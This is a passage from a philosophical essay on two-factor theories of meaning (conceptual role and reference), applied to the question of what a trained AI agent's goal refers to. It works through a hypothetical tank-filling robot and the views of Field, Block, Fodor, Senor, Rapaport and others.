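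Holism also led to the objection that roles can't combine the way meanings do. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore illustrated it with brown cows, and Block retells their example with snakes. Someone is confident that a rattling snake is dangerous but doubts that a given snake is, since most snakes are harmless, and also doubts that a given rattling thing is. Fodor and Lepore argued that the high probability can't be a function of the two low ones. Block replies that they were comparing single numbers, whereas a role is a function from sentences to probabilities. The role of "this snake is dangerous" already includes the sentence's high probability on the condition that the snake is rattling. This reply answers the objection but requires accepting holism in full, because it makes facts about rattling part of the role of "snake".

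### Changes of mind and new ideas

Gilbert Harman objected that Field's account leaves no room for people to revise their beliefs. As Block reconstructs the argument, Bayesians don't reject claims they used to accept, but only change their credence from, say, 0.67 to 0.52. Block isn't persuaded, because for a Bayesian, changing one's mind consists in changing one's credence. The two sides disagree about theory, and Harman can't win the argument by insisting on the older notion of revision as rejecting a claim one had accepted.

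Block seems right about this, but conditioning does exclude one kind of revision. Harper (2022) points out in *Rational Conceptual Change* that an agent that learns by conditioning can't revise evidence it has already accepted. The evidence gets a credence of 1, and no later conditioning can lower it.

This causes a problem for goals. Suppose the robot that values water accepts as evidence that A and B are either both true or both false. V(B) rises to 1, and further conditioning can never give A and B different desirabilities. If the plant later switches to coolant, the robot will still treat a triggered sensor as proof that the tank holds water.

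Jeffrey also proposed a milder learning rule, on which evidence can raise a credence without raising it to 1. If the robot's credence that A and B agree goes from 0.93 to 0.99, V(B) rises to about 0.993, and the two sentences still have different roles. An engineer who wants the robot to keep distinguishing water from whatever triggers the sensor has a reason to prefer this rule.

Block also worries that conditioning can't account for hypotheses the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose the sensor starts firing in an empty tank because minerals have built up on it. If the robot has no sentence about mineral build-up, conditioning can't produce one, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities the robot already represents. In Block's view, Bayesians can accept that people come up with new hypotheses, but they have to treat those hypotheses as given by some process outside their theory,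 which leaves the theory incomplete.

For Block the gap matters because conceptual role includes this kind of thinking. When evidence tells against a hypothesis, people often infer an obvious variant of it that uses a revised version of an old idea, and no list of conditional credences over the old sentences will capture that step. (Field's papers on theory change bear on the larger question of what happens when an agent replaces its whole model.)

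### A billion probabilities

Harman also calculated how many conditional probabilities an agent needs in order to update on its evidence. Thirty evidence propositions require about a billion, presumably because thirty yes-or-no propositions have 2³⁰ combinations. No person keeps track of that many numbers, and Block concludes that any Bayesian account must be very far removed from actual reasoning.

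The figure is less of a problem for an engineered agent. Suppose that thirty sensor readings are independent of one another once we know whether the tank holds water. Then the robot needs only 61 numbers, one for the credence that the tank holds water and two for each reading, and it can work out the rest when it needs them. We also don't have to write out a billion numbers to show that A and B have different roles, because it is enough to find one condition on which their probabilities differ. But independence is a strong assumption, and a real network may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to any of the 61 numbers.

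Field's definition departs from actual reasoning, which forces a choice that Block says nobody had discussed, between basing conceptual roles on how an agent ought to reason and basing them on how it does reason. Dietz's summary of Field suggests the first option, since in it roles constrain which degrees of belief are *reasonable*. For example, a logical truth should get the highest credence, and a sentence should get the same credence as its double negation. If we choose the second option, we may have to count people's mistakes as part of what they mean. Many people expect tails after a run of heads, but it would be odd to treat the gambler's fallacy as part of the meaning of "coin". Block says he isn't sure how to answer.

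The result about desirability holds only for coherent agents. Suppose tests show that a robot works harder to bring about A than B. If its credences and values are coherent, A and B must have different roles. But an incoherent robot could be equally confident of both under every condition and still work harder for A, perhaps because its training rewarded the wording of A more often. The engineers would need to check its credences separately before concluding anything about roles.

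### Why Field wanted reference as well

The table of credences does not make A a sentence about water. If the robot in plant B has the same four credences, they fit "the tank holds coolant" just as well. Brown argues more generally that probability theory is a formal calculus, which stays the same if we swap one non-logical word for another throughout. Brown concludes that sentences must already have content before anyone can attach credences to them, which is a problem for any attempt to derive the meaning of "cat" from conditional credences.

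According to Dietz, Field took sentence meaning to include both conceptual role and truth conditions. Field can therefore answer much as Block answered Fodor, by letting truth conditions settle what a sentence is about. But he still has to describe the credences without mentioning the content of the sentences, and Block concedes that describing conceptual roles in non-semantic terms is a daunting project.

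Field had given a reason for wanting truth conditions five years earlier. *Field's Logic of Truth* recounts an example from his 1972 paper, in which a trustworthy friend tells him that there is a foot of snow in Alabama and he becomes far more confident that there is. To explain this, we have to know the conditions under which the friend's sentence is true and recognise that the friend's belief and Field's new belief are true under the same conditions. A conditional credence can record that Field trusts his friend about snow, but it doesn't connect the sentence or either belief with the snow. The engineers are in a similar position when they read the robot's credence in A off a screen and decide whether to send someone to look at the tank.

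Field later changed his mind about truth and came to treat "true" as a logical device for saying things that would otherwise take infinitely many sentences, such as that everything the Pope says is true. On this view, a speaker first learns to use "true" for sentences of her own language and then extends it to other languages by translating them. An engineer who calls A false when the robot in plant B accepts it is relying on a translation of A as "the tank holds water". The robot's credences fit "the tank holds coolant" equally well, so the engineer needs some other reason to choose between the two translations, which a theory of reference might provide.

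## What fixes the thing an AI's goal refers to

A theory of reference has to explain what makes an internal representation stand for one thing rather than another. Five years before his paper on conceptual role, Hartry Field explained why philosophers still lacked such a theory and what a good one would have to do.

### Field's reading of Tarski

Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, asked what Alfred Tarski had achieved by defining truth. On Field's reading, Tarski showed how the truth of a sentence depends on what its basic parts refer to and on how the sentence combines them. For a simple language, the rules include these:

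1. A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the name denotes something and the predicate applies to that thing.
2. The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence isn't true.
3. A conjunction is true if and only if both of its halves are true.

Field calls the relation between a basic word and what it stands for *primitive denotation*. The rules for truth presuppose this relation, so they reduce truth to reference without explaining reference.

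Tarski thought he had done more, because he could replace "denotes" with a list: "Deutschland" denotes Germany, "Frankreich" denotes France, and so on. Field compares this to a nineteenth-century chemist who defines valence, the number that represents how an element combines with others, by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on. The list may be correct, but it doesn't explain why potassium has the valence it has. Physicists and chemists later explained that through the structure of atoms. Field adds that if lists were good enough, someone could make witchcraft scientifically respectable by listing every witch with her victims.

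Field's rules extend easily to goals, though he doesn't discuss goals. A robot achieves the goal that the tank be full of W if and only if the tank is full of the stuff that W denotes. Field applies his rules to individual uses of a word, since "John" refers to different people on different occasions. W can therefore denote water in one robot and coolant in the other. A line such as "W = water" in the engineers' manual may be correct, but it only lists what W denotes and doesn't explain why W denotes it.

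### History, indication and function

Bertrand Russell held that a name like "Cicero" refers by way of a description, such as "the denouncer of Catiline". The words in the description must then get their reference from somewhere, and Russell had to trace it back eventually to things the speaker is directly acquainted with. Field found that implausible. He had more hope for the causal theories that Saul Kripke and others were developing. On these theories, "Cicero" denotes Cicero because a causal network connects our use of the name to the man. The people who first used the name had contact with him, and later speakers got the name from earlier ones. Field didn't think that anyone, including Kripke, expected a *purely* causal theory to succeed.

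W also has a causal history, even though nobody passed it down to the tank robot, and in plant A that history involves water and no coolant. A causal theory therefore seems to give Putnam's result, with W referring to water in plant A and to coolant in plant B.

On another approach, a state refers to what it reliably indicates, as smoke indicates fire. Such correlations are everywhere, so philosophers usually add that the system must use the information. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that many philosophers think even this isn't enough, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose someone pipes coolant into plant A, and the robot comes to accept that the tank is full of W. If W refers to whatever reliably activates it, then it refers to anything that triggers the sensor, including coolant, and the robot has made no mistake.

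Errors become possible again if W has a function that it can fail to perform. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual area V1, whose function is to detect edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it represents an edge that isn't there. On some theories, learning can also create functions, without natural selection.

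The robot's training presumably preserved W because W carried information that helped the robot open the valve at the right times. It is harder to say whether that information was about water, any liquid that triggers the sensor, or the sensor's own signal, because in plant A the three always occurred together.

### Why goals are harder than beliefs

A tank that will be full tomorrow can't have caused a goal that the robot has today. Field's approach solves part of this problem, because the outcome doesn't have to exist yet if the parts of its representation already refer. In this case they can, because the robot has already had contact with the tank and the liquid. Similarly, a system could aim to build a molecule that nobody has ever made, provided it can represent the atoms and bonds. The approach doesn't help explain what a simple controller's goal refers to if its goal state has no parts.

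Reliable indication fails for goals in another way. The belief that the tank is full tends to be active when the tank is full, but the goal of having a full tank drives the robot's behaviour when the tank is low. If the active goal stood for whatever it correlates with, a robot that keeps filling its tank would have the goal of having a low tank. So it makes more sense to look at the effects of goal states than at their causes.

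*Success semantics* takes this approach. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) describes it as a theory that explains the truth conditions of representations through the success conditions of the actions they lead to. The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, and J. T. Whyte developed it. For Whyte, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will fulfil the desire behind the action. The robot opens the valve because its goal is for the tank to be full of W and it believes that opening the valve lets in W. On this view, that belief is true if opening the valve would achieve the goal.

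This explains beliefs through desires, so desires need an explanation too. An obvious one is that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. But each explanation then depends on the other, and together they don't determine which liquid W refers to. They fit the robot in plant A equally well whether W means water in both the goal and the belief or coolant in both. If W means coolant, the robot is wrong about the valve and would never achieve its goal, but the two explanations don't rule that out.

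Whyte proposed, roughly, that a desire is for whatever normally makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour it caused. Wittgenstein had mocked a cruder version of this idea, on which a desire is for whatever makes it go away. On that version, if someone wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, he wanted the punch. Whyte can answer that the punch doesn't reinforce reaching for apples.

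The tank robot is a harder case for him. It stops trying when the sensor fires, and coolant or a wet rag would stop it as well as water would. The word "normally" may exclude the coolant and the rag, since neither played a part in training, but it can't exclude the sensor's signal, which was present every time the robot stopped trying in training. González de Prado Salas argues that success semantics still has unsolved problems, even after later philosophers revised it.

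Ruth Millikan and David Papineau base their accounts on selection instead. On views like theirs, a desire's function is to help produce a certain result, and that result is its satisfaction condition. A desire can have this function even if it usually fails, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although very few of them do.

Selection favours a state for a whole chain of effects, so the theory needs a principled way to decide which effect the state refers to. A taste for sweet things led people's ancestors to eat fruit, which gave them energy, which helped them to have children. But someone who wants a biscuit doesn't thereby want energy or children. The theory also has to explain new desires, such as wanting to finish a crossword, which didn't help anyone's ancestors to have children. This second problem seems less serious for AI systems, because training gives them a recent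 history of selection that engineers can look up.

### Whether language models' words refer

A language model's words may also get their reference from the text it learned from. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants accidentally tracing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student named Luke texting the same sentence to a friend after reading it in a very short article. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message refers to Peano, even though its claim is false because Gödel proved the result.

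Luke knows about Peano only from one article, and what he believes about him fits Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same article gets a word with the same history, so its lack of experience of the world doesn't show that its words fail to refer. They think the important question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they leave it open.

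An AI system may not belong to the linguistic community, because a speaker may have to *intend* to use a word as the community uses it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that children meet this requirement without being able to describe it, so it can't be very demanding. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. Luke's ignorance therefore doesn't show that he could refer to the thing without the intention. This seems right, so the example of Luke can't settle the matter for a system that might have no intentions at all. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch is more optimistic. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours, and argues that training can still pass on the reference of names.

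Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke himself required the intention. He also argues that history alone couldn't explain reference even for people. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H2O has to mention something that is true of H2O and false of the other candidates. History rules out XYZ, because no English speaker has ever come across it, but it doesn't rule out oxygen, because everyone who has come across water has also come across the oxygen in it.

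Ostertag considers whether experts could settle what "water" refers to, but chemists don't use the word in one way either. They mean something less exact when they ask for a warm water bath than when they run an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds.

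Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist approach and direct the same criticism at Coelho Mollo and Millière. In two-factor terms, a sceptic about reference can accept that a model's words have conceptual roles while denying that they have referents. A goal made of such words would guide the model's behaviour but have no satisfaction condition of its own. People could still supply one by interpreting the goal, as they could with the ants' pattern.

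Coelho Mollo and Millière base their case on causal links and function rather than on speech communities. They agree that text gives a model indirect causal links to the world, much as most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. But they also require a suitable function, and they don't think next-word prediction is generally enough to provide one, because success at it depends only on text. They look instead to the later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers partly for truth. If training strengthens an internal state because that state helps to produce true answers, the state's success depends on how the world is.

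This argument has the same problem as the tank robot, with human judgement in place of the sensor. The people who rank the answers reward what they *judge* to be true. Training would therefore have strengthened the same states if their function were to produce answers that people accept, except where somebody caught or missed a mistake.

In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that attaching a language model to a robot's body doesn't give its states new referents. In their view, reference depends on whether training selected the states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. They mention newer robot systems trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement, where training keeps some states because they help the system change the world in a certain way. A theory of reference for goals needs something close to this kind of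 selection.

A commenter on the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that people also tune ordinary feedback controllers to behave successfully. If tuning is enough for reference, a boiler controller refers to things too. A defender could accept this, since Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with contentful states has a mind.

### Reward, designers, authors and surroundings

These theories suggest four things a trained goal might refer to: what caused reward during training, what the designers intended, what the training text's writers referred to, and what the system interacts with now.

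If reward determines what the goal refers to, it matters how the engineers in plant A scored their robot, which the case so far doesn't specify. If they gave a point whenever the sensor fired, the liquid earned points only by triggering the sensor, so the best candidates for what the goal refers to are the signal itself and whatever triggers the sensor. If they instead gave points when a laboratory test found water in a sample from the tank, then water caused the points, and there is a much better case that training selected the robot's goal for producing a tank of water. The two robots could end up with exactly the same network and still differ in what their goals were selected for.

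The score was also present whenever training strengthened the goal. But this robot's planning doesn't represent the score, which only changes the network from outside. That is a reason not to count the score as what the goal refers to, though the reason wouldn't apply to a system that modeled its own training.

If designers' intentions fix what the goal refers to, the robot's goal refers to water as long as the engineers had water in mind. Intentions do seem to settle what many artefacts are for, but the purpose someone gives a thing can differ from the thing's own goal. A family may buy a dog to deter burglars, while the dog may only want to bark at strangers. If the engineers wanted water but rewarded the robot for the sensor's reading, their intention determines what would count as a failure of their project, but perhaps not what the robot is trying to do.

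The people who wrote the training text matter only if the system learned from text. Suppose the engineers replace the robot with a language model that controls the valve, and tell it in English to keep the tank full of water. If Mandelkern and Linzen's hopeful view is right, "water" in the model's plans refers to H2O because the people who wrote its training text used the word for H2O. The same model with the same instruction in plant B would then fill the tank with the wrong liquid, whereas a robot trained in plant B might achieve its goal with that liquid.

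That follows only if the state that steers the model has the same content as the words it produces. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn against assuming so, because a system might use our words to express contents of its own. They imagine a system that searches medical, traffic and weather data for the cause of a fall in life expectancy, and finds a factor that no human language has a word for. The tank robot's W might also stand for something we have no word for, such as any conductive substance that touches the sensor for three seconds, and then none of the three descriptions of its goal would be right.

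If the robot's present surroundings determine what its goal refers to, the goal refers to water for as long as the robot stays in plant A. But if the referent depended only on present surroundings, it would change whenever somebody moved the robot, so the robot could never be in the wrong place for its goal.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask similar questions about an invented system called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant a score of 550. Its designers trained it on the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants. With different training data, the same program could have estimated political affiliation instead. So the applicant can't learn from a diagram of the network why her number is about credit, and Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the system, beginning with its causal history. They also think existing theories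 of this sort are too closely tied to humans, and that philosophers need more abstract versions for AI.

SmartCredit's output, like the robot's scoring, can be read in more than one way. It could represent how likely an applicant is to repay, or what a human assessor would have said about her. The training scores came from assessors, which favours the second reading, but the bank's purposes favour the first.

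### Which liquid the robot in plant A wants

None of these writers discusses the tank robot, so the verdicts below are applications of their theories.

| What fixes the referent | Goal of the robot in plant A | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal history | A tank full of water | Other things in the same history, such as hydrogen, oxygen and the sensor's signal |
| Reliable indication (of W, not of the goal state) | A tank full of whatever triggers the sensor | Whether W indicates the liquid or only the signal |
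| What ends and reinforces the effort | The sensor fires | Whether "normally" extends the goal to the water behind the signal |
| Trained function, scored by the sensor | A tank full of whatever triggers the sensor, or a firing sensor | Which of these two effects the training selected for |
| Trained function, scored by a laboratory test | A tank full of water | How pure the water must be, and anything else the test can't distinguish |
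| Designers' intentions | A tank full of water, if they meant water | Whether this is the robot's goal or only theirs |
| Present surroundings | A tank full of water | Whether the robot could ever be in the wrong place |

Several rows give water as the answer, but none does so without further assumptions. Ostertag's objection is especially strong against the causal row, because the robot has no intentions about words and no chemists to defer to. Combining theories helps to some extent, since indication excludes oxygen and history excludes coolant, though neither excludes both. Indication excludes oxygen because the tank contains air when it is low, and air is about a fifth oxygen, so the sensor's firing is little evidence of whether there is oxygen in the tank. Hydrogen is harder to exclude, because during training the tank held much of it only when it held water. But hydrogen gas presumably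 wouldn't trigger the sensor, so we can exclude it by asking what *would* happen if someone filled the tank with it.

The sensor's signal passes both tests. It was present throughout training, and it is a better guide to W's activity than water is. Training the robot with a second source of information, such as a scale under the tank, would weaken the case for the signal. If W responded to either device, water would have been present every time, but neither device's signal would have been. The training would fit equally well with the goal that *one or the other* device respond, but that reading is less natural and doesn't explain why the two devices usually agreed.

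Perhaps there is sometimes no fact about which candidate is the referent. Field set such cases aside in 1972, saying that they would need more complex devices than his rules. Even then, the engineers could sometimes say whether a robot had achieved its goal. The robot has succeeded on all three of the original descriptions if the tank is full of water and the sensor is firing, and it has failed on all three if the tank is empty and the sensor is silent. The answer depends on the choice of referent only when the sensor's state doesn't match whether there is water in the tank, as when the tank contains coolant or someone is holding a wet rag against the sensor.

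## The objection that nothing holds the two factors together

One theory specifies the role of the tank robot's W and another specifies its referent, so it may seem that any role could go with any referent. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor argued that this is fatal to two-factor theories.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor opposed every version of conceptual role semantics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. On his own theory, which he called "informational atomism", a representation gets its content from its connections to the world, not from its connections to other representations.

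Fodor thought that anyone who bases content on role has to explain how a role could amount to a content. Senor sets out the answer that Fodor found most plausible for his opponents to give. Thoughts cause one another in patterns that may match the patterns in which propositions entail and exclude one another. If the patterns match, each thought can express the proposition in the corresponding position. For example, the thought that Felix is a cat tends to cause the thought that Felix is an animal, and the first proposition entails the second. On this account a role picks out a proposition, and every proposition has a truth condition.

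Fodor then turned to Twin Earth. His argument, which Senor quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

1. The role of a thought determines which proposition it expresses.
2. Fodor's thought "water is wet" has the same role as his twin's matching thought.
3. Fodor's thought expresses the proposition that water is wet, so his twin's thought does too.
4. That proposition is true if and only if water is wet.
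5. But causal relations also determine a truth condition. The twin's thought has causal connections with XYZ, so it is true if and only if XYZ is wet.
6. Water isn't XYZ. So the twin's thought both is and isn't true because of the facts about water.

XYZ is at least very similar to water. Fodor added that the theory also allows much stranger combinations, such as a thought that gets the truth condition "dogs are animals" from its causal connections and "grass is purple" from its role. Someone with this thought would presumably reject it whenever she looked at a lawn, even though it would be true, because dogs are animals.

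Fodor and Ernest LePore returned to Block's theory in their book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, an article version of that critique, relies mainly on the argument about brown cows. But it also contrasts "Old Testament" theories, on which a word's meaning depends on its relation to things in the world, with "New Testament" theories, on which it depends on the word's role in a language. Fodor and LePore suspect that the two are incompatible. A two-factor theorist accepts both, and so has to show that they are compatible. Fodor and LePore also insist that it can't be a brute fact that "dog" means dog and not proton. By the same standard, it shouldn't be a brute fact that a particular role goes with a particular referent.

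### Senor's reply

Senor denies that two-factor theorists accept the first step. Neither McGinn nor Block lets the role supply a truth condition of its own. The twin's thought therefore has only one truth condition, that XYZ is wet, and there is no contradiction.

Senor also shows that the theory Fodor attacked would be even worse than Fodor thought. Suppose each factor did supply a truth condition. If the two conditions were always the same, one of the factors would be redundant. If they could differ, we would have to combine them. If we joined them with "or", a traveller from Earth who looked at XYZ and thought "that's water" would be right. If we joined them with "and", someone could be wrong to think that water is wet even though water is wet.

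The same would go for goals. With "or", the robot in plant B would succeed with a tank of either liquid. With "and", it would need a tank full of water and full of coolant at the same time.

Senor suspects that Fodor started from a theory on which role has to supply all of meaning, and then just added reference to it. Block makes a similar complaint about the brown cow example. He says that Fodor and LePore's problem arises only because they assume that "brown" means the property of being brown, which isn't an account of the word's inferential role.

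Senor's reply deals with the contradiction, but it leaves a version of the case about dogs and grass. We can describe a thought that has the role "grass is purple" has for us, and whose only truth condition is that dogs are animals. The reply doesn't exclude such a thought, and McGinn's claim that the factors are independent seems to allow it.

It isn't obvious that this is a problem, since a rectangle's length and width can also vary independently. But a rectangle's length and width together determine its area, whereas it is hard to say what belief the two factors determine in the owner of the strange thought. If we report her as believing that grass is purple, we get the truth condition wrong. If we report her as believing that dogs are animals, we get wrong everything that she would infer from the thought or do because of it.

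### How strange a pairing can get

By Field's rules, the truth condition of a sentence depends on what its parts refer to, so a sentence can have a strange truth condition only if some of its words have a strange reference. The simplest way to produce Fodor's case is to let the thinker's "grass" refer to dogs and her "purple" apply to animals. But then those words would have the same strange reference in all her other thoughts. Her thought "grass needs mowing" would be true only if dogs need mowing. Most of her beliefs about grass would be false, and nearly everything she tried to do to it would fail.

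The role of her word "grass" also includes what prompts her to use it. She accepts "there is grass here" when she has a certain kind of green visual impression. If "grass" refers to dogs because dogs cause her to use it, then dogs must have been giving her those impressions. The case therefore requires dogs that look like grass to her, which makes it another Twin Earth case.

However, this doesn't apply to words that people learn from one another. Block imagines moving to a place whose dialect is like English except that "chair" and "chase" have swapped meanings. In a variation on his example, the newcomer hasn't noticed the swap and, being tired, asks for a chair. If her neighbours' usage determines what her word refers to, as experts' usage does for Putnam's "elm", she has asked for a chase. It seems possible for her word to have the role of "chair" and refer to chasing in this way, though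 her neighbours would soon clear up the confusion.

The tank robot didn't get W from anyone else, so on a causal theory W must refer to something the robot has had contact with through its sensor or valve. That already excludes most of the strange candidates.

### Block's answer

Block has his own account of how the two factors fit together. He thinks role comes first, because it determines what kind of reference a word has. His example comes from Saul Kripke. Suppose Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did, but was an Egyptian fig merchant who went around telling people he had been found in the bulrushes and had seen a burning bush. Kripke's readers tend to agree that Moses would still have existed, but the Bible's stories about him would be false. So "Moses" refers to the person with the right causal connection to our use of the name, even if he doesn't fit the stories.

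Names could have worked differently. If "Moses" referred to whoever fitted enough of the stories, then on learning that nobody did, we should conclude that there never was a Moses. Which conclusion is right depends on how names function in our thinking, and we can discover how they function just by considering imaginary cases. Block counts this function as part of a name's conceptual role, so he concludes that the role determines which theory of reference is true of the name.

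(He warns that people's reactions aren't always a good guide to how words function. Some philosophers once felt that there was something semantically wrong with "I just drank a glass of H2O", presumably because it mixes a scientific term with everyday ones.)

The role still doesn't determine the referent, as Twin Earth shows, but it does exclude some pairings. If "Moses" has the role that names have for us, it can't refer to a stranger who fits the stories better than the fig merchant does. But on Block's answer, the role settles only the form of the reference relation. If the role of "grass" makes it refer to whatever has the right causal connection to its use, the role doesn't limit what that might be, and the causal facts have to rule out dogs as the referent.

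Toribio therefore calls Block's link "metatheoretical", meaning that it helps philosophers choose a theory of reference but doesn't explain how a person's ability to tell things apart connects her thoughts with the right things. She points out that even McGinn says understanding forms "a bridge of sorts" between role and reference, though he then treats understanding as just another attitude to a proposition. She seems right that Block doesn't explain this connection, but he never claimed to have a complete theory of the external factor.

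Block could also reply by drawing on his remarks on interpretation. An interpreter can attribute only so many irrational beliefs to someone before she no longer understands what she is attributing. If an alien's inferences differ too much from ours, we can't translate what it says. So nobody could sensibly translate the strange thought as "dogs are animals".

That does limit translation, but coherence alone doesn't determine what each word refers to. Suppose we interpret the robot's phrase "the tank" as referring to a pump next door, and "is full" as true of the pump if and only if the tank is full. With matching changes elsewhere, every sentence the robot accepts keeps its truth value and every inference is as good as before. To reject this interpretation, we need facts about the robot's causal relations to the tank and the pump.

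### Which factor counts as correct

A related objection concerns mistakes. If every use of a concept helped to determine its meaning, no use could be a misuse. Reliable indication has the same problem with error. A separate referential factor seems to help, because it supplies a standard that a thinker's use can fail to meet. But if her use suggests one meaning and the word's reference suggests another, we need a reason to favor reference. If we favor it because we already think that she made a mistake, we are assuming what we wanted to explain.

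Part of the answer is Senor's reply to Fodor, that the conceptual role doesn't supply a rival truth condition. Suppose W refers to water, and someone pipes coolant into plant A. The robot's belief that the tank is full of W is false because the tank holds coolant, so the mismatch is between the belief and the tank, not between the two factors. Any theory of reference still has to explain why W refers to water and not to water *or* coolant, whether or not it is combined with conceptual roles.

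The Moses example suggests a further reply, although Block doesn't use it for this purpose. Someone who learned about the fig merchant would give up the stories and go on using the name for the same man. She would resolve the conflict in favor of reference herself, so a theorist needn't impose that choice on her.

The robot with the better model could do something similar, because it has separate sentences for water and for what triggers its sensor, and so can treat a reading as misleading. The original robot has only W and cannot correct its sensor, so the objection is stronger against it. There may be no fact about whether a tank of coolant counts as a mistake for that robot or as another kind of success.

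### Whether role is enough

We could avoid the problem of joining two factors by dropping one of them. Fodor dropped role, while *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* drops reference, at least for some purposes. Its author, Rapaport, accepts that theorists can describe both factors but argues that only the internal one helps explain how someone understands a language.

Rapaport uses a computer model of a thinker, Cassie, whose mind is a network of linked nodes. Her node for "round" gets its meaning from its place in the network. An observer, Oscar, might say that Cassie's word refers to a certain round object, but Cassie can't inspect that relation, because she has only her own representation of the object. Oscar can't inspect it either, since he can only compare his representation of her word with his representation of the object. Rapaport assumes that truth and reference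 exist, but concludes that they can't be necessary for understanding if no thinker has access to them.

Fred Dretske mocked a similar view by saying that however fast you turn the crank, you won't get ice cream unless you put cream in. For a thinker, he said, the cream is the relation between its representations and the situations outside it. Block replies that his own theory includes this relation and something more. Rapaport can't give that reply, so he has to show that the relation isn't needed.

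Rapaport takes an example from Barry Loewer. Arabella looks out of the window and says "Es schneit". Barbarella, who knows German, concludes that it is snowing. Loewer thought that to reach this conclusion she must know that the sentence is true if and only if it is snowing. Rapaport answers that she only has to understand the sentence in terms of her own concepts and accept a rule that people should normally believe what reliable speakers say. The rule doesn't mention truth, and it allows that Arabella may be looking at fake snow on a film set. The same reply would apply to Field's example of the friend who tells him about snow in Alabama.

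But a reliable speaker is normally one whose statements are mostly *true*. Rapaport could say instead that Arabella is reliable if her statements mostly agree with what Barbarella later comes to believe. That might explain why Barbarella trusts her, but not why people who trust Arabella tend to be wearing the right shoes.

William Lycan, crediting Dowty, made the related point that a language with truth conditions gives a population an advantage in natural selection. Rapaport treats this as a kind of negotiation with the world, and says that once we grant input from outside, the rest of the account is internal.

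For an agent that acts, the effects of its actions are external too. The robot can't inspect the pipes, but they help determine whether it fills its tank with water. So we may need a relation to explain an agent's success even if the agent has no access to it. Rapaport is probably right that the internal factor is enough to explain how the robot gets from sensor readings to valve movements. But if the engineers considered only that factor, they could explain every valve movement without knowing what would count as achieving the robot's goal.

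### A goal with an unrelated referent

None of these writers asks whether a goal could have the same role as the goal of filling the tank but refer to something unrelated. Suppose that the robot in plant A had the goal ⟨the car park is empty, *k*⟩, where *k* is the content role of "the tank is full of W". It would still open the valve when the sensor stopped firing. It would achieve its goal every Sunday, when nobody comes to work, but this would not affect what it did.

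If the designers' intentions fixed the referent, a mix-up could produce this goal. The engineers might have misread a wiring diagram and thought they were training a robot to clear the car park. It seems much more natural to say that they failed to give it that goal.

Treating an empty car park as the satisfaction condition of the robot's goal also conflicts with the definition of a goal state, which has to steer an agent's choices toward some outcome. Nothing in the robot steers it toward an empty car park. So we might require that a goal's satisfaction condition be something that its role tends to produce in suitable surroundings. Beliefs don't have to meet this requirement, so in this respect the two factors are more closely connected in goals than in beliefs.

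The requirement is too strict, because people can pursue goals by hopeless methods. Someone who dances to bring rain wants rain, even if dancing never produces any. We could require instead that the role tend to produce the outcome *if the agent's beliefs are true*. But this condition has the same weakness here as in success semantics, because we can reinterpret the beliefs to suit the goal. For example, we could say the robot believes that opening the valve makes people drive home and that the sensor fires when the last car has left.

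The dancer's belief about rain has a history that involves rain, since she has seen it, needed it and heard that dancing brings it. The robot has never interacted with cars, so we have no reason to attribute beliefs about them to it. The way the robot came to have its role, which depends on its training, excludes the car park.

### Training as the link

Toribio thinks a theory of content has to explain how learning connects a thinker's internal states with the world, because what an individual learns affects how well it copes, which affects how it develops. She doesn't discuss training AI systems, but the robot's training is a simple example of this kind of feedback. The robot moves the valve, the contents of the tank change, the engineers' scoring system awards points, and the training process adjusts the network.

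The robot's role therefore depends on what the liquid did. If the tank had drained faster, training might have produced a robot that opened the valve sooner. McGinn may be right that we can define role and reference independently, but training can still link them causally.

The two factors are causally linked, not merely correlated. Suppose the morning shift arrives at eight, when the tank usually runs low. Throughout training, the car park would fill up just as the robot started work. But the robot would have turned out the same if everyone had come by bus, so the cars correlate with its role without having helped to produce it.

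We can use the same kind of test on the liquid. Suppose someone had switched the pipes in plant A to coolant halfway through training. If the sensor determined the score, the robot would have turned out the same. If the laboratory test determined it, a tank full of coolant would have scored nothing, and further training would have weakened the robot's habit of opening the valve.

With the laboratory test, the role depends on the liquid being water, while with the sensor it depends only on the liquid triggering the sensor. In general, training makes the role depend on whatever affected the score, and can't make it depend on anything more specific.

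The robot in plant B got its role from its own training. If its engineers used a test for coolant, its role depends on coolant the way the first robot's role depends on water. The two robots then have the same role with different referents, and there is an explanation for each pairing of role and referent, which is what a two-factor theorist wants from a Twin Earth case.

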